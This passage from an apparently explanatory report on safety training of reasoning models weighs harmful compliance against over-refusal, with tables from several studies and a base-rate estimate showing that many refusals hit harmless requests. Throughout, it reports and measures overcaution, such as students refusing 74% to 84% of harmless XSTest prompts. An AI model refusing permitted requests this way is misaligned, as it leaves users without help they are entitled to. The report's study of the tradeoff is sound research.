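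The test favoured this method, so its advantage in efficiency over STAR-1, which used 915 examples, may be smaller than it looks. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained on 100 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and tested on the other 150. All 250 come from one handwritten collection, so their student had practised on the same style of question, while the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 students had not. At 32 billion parameters, their student refused 7.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.4% for STAR-1 and 16.0% for RealSafe-R1. The students may not all have been tested on the same prompts, because 12.4% can't be a share of 150 but is exactly 31 out of 250.

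Lu and colleagues trained on all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which they also list as one of their five tests of over-refusal. Anyone who trains on XSTest needs a different test for over-refusal, such as OR-Bench.

### How many harmless examples to add

In and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples while keeping ALTTRAIN's total at 1,000.

| Harmless examples | 7B: harmless refused | 7B: harmful compliance | 8B: harmless refused | 8B: harmful compliance |
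|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 2.3% | 84.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 5.6% | 52.0% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 51.6% | 11.2% | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 73.4% | 0.8% | 73.8% |

Adding the first 100 harmless examples cut the 8B student's over-refusal by 71 points and raised its harmful compliance by only 3. The tradeoff was worse for the 7B student, whose over-refusal fell by 53 points while its harmful compliance rose by 12. With 500 examples, over-refusal almost disappeared, but harmful compliance rose most of the way back to the untrained students' rate of 82% to 84%.

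Half the examples is not always too many, since the 915 counterexamples made up almost half of the enlarged STAR-1 set and its students remained 90.3% safe. Length may explain the difference from ALTTRAIN, whose harmful examples stop after a few sentences while its harmless ones include a full trace and answer. In an even mix, nearly all the tokens would come from harmless examples. A builder should therefore count tokens as well as examples, and try several mixes between 10% and 50%, a range that In and colleagues did not test.

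Making the whole dataset larger worked better than changing the mix.

| ALTTRAIN examples | 7B: harmless refused | 7B: harmful compliance | 8B: harmless refused | 8B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71.6% | 7.2% | 22.0% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.6% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% |

When the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, the number of harmless prompts the 7B student refused fell from 79 to 6, and its harmful compliance also fell. Reasoning scores changed by about a point. This is the most encouraging result on over-refusal, because a student that simply refused less would have complied with more harmful requests. In and colleagues suggest that the larger set shows the student a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests, which helps it calibrate its assessments. The longer training could also have contributed.

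The result qualifies the earlier finding that about 1,000 good traces are enough. A student can learn to refuse from that many, but it may need several thousand to learn when not to refuse.

### Drawing a line inside one topic

Some operators need a student to refuse some requests on a topic and answer others. A civics tutor, for example, might have to refuse to write targeted political propaganda about an election but answer factual questions about it. López-Ávila and colleagues tried to teach this distinction to Qwen3-8B.

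Training only on refusals of political manipulation raised the refusal rate on such prompts from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the same model refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so much of the drop in unsafe responses may have come from refusing almost anything that looked sensitive.

To teach the student to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the researchers had a language model turn each harmful training prompt into a pair of prompts, a paraphrase that the student should refuse and a harmless request on the same subject that it should answer. They then trained with and without about 5,000 of the harmless requests and compared the results on 1,539 new pairs.

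| | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The student answered 443 more harmless requests and refused 64 fewer harmful ones. On the harmless prompts, the training penalised the student for moving away from the token probabilities it had before safety training, rather than simply having it imitate answers. This may be why thousands of harmless examples weakened its refusals so little.

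In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced SafeChain's answers to harmless prompts with ones that the student wrote and a guard model checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The original answers had not been checked this way, so the filtering may explain some of the improvement. Having the student answer the harmless prompts is still easy to try, and it fits the evidence that self-written traces help preserve reasoning.

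These results cover one topic and mainly one model, and Qwen3-8B rarely refused harmless prompts to begin with. The method also requires someone to decide which requests count as harmless. People disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation, so the builder has to write the rule down before generating any pairs.

### When harmful requests are rare

Tests of safety and over-refusal often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Real users mostly ask harmless questions, which changes what an over-refusal rate means in practice. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which h = 100 are harmful and a = 2,000 are harmless but contain alarming language. These figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. If the student refuses a share s of the harmful requests and a share r of the harmless look-alikes, the share of its refusals that are mistakes is

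$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+h\,s}$$

The table applies this to three of the results above, counting every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal and assuming the student answers all 97,900 ordinary requests.

| Training data | r | s | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 31.1% | 94.0% | 622 | 94 | 87% |
| STAR-1 with 915 counterexamples | 21.9% | 90.3% | 438 | 90 | 83% |
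| ALTTRAIN, 3,000 examples (7B) | 2.4% | 89.6% | 48 | 90 | 35% |

Even the student that refuses only 2.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is wrong in about a third of its refusals. When the student is trained on STAR-1 alone, nearly seven out of eight refusals are of harmless requests.

By the same figures, adding the 915 counterexamples prevents 184 mistaken refusals and allows about 4 more harmful responses, or roughly 50 fewer mistaken refusals for each extra harmful response. Adding them is worthwhile if one harmful response does less damage than 50 mistaken refusals. That may be true of a rude joke, but not of usable instructions for a weapon. The ratio also depends on who uses the service. If harmful requests were as common as harmless look-alikes, it would fall to about 2.5, and the counterexamples would be much harder to justify.

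XSTest doesn't measure how often the student refuses the 97,900 ordinary requests. If the student refused just 0.5% of them, that would add about 490 mistaken refusals, about ten times the ALTTRAIN student's 48. A builder should also run a large sample of everyday requests through the student, and use real traffic to estimate a and h before choosing between two versions.
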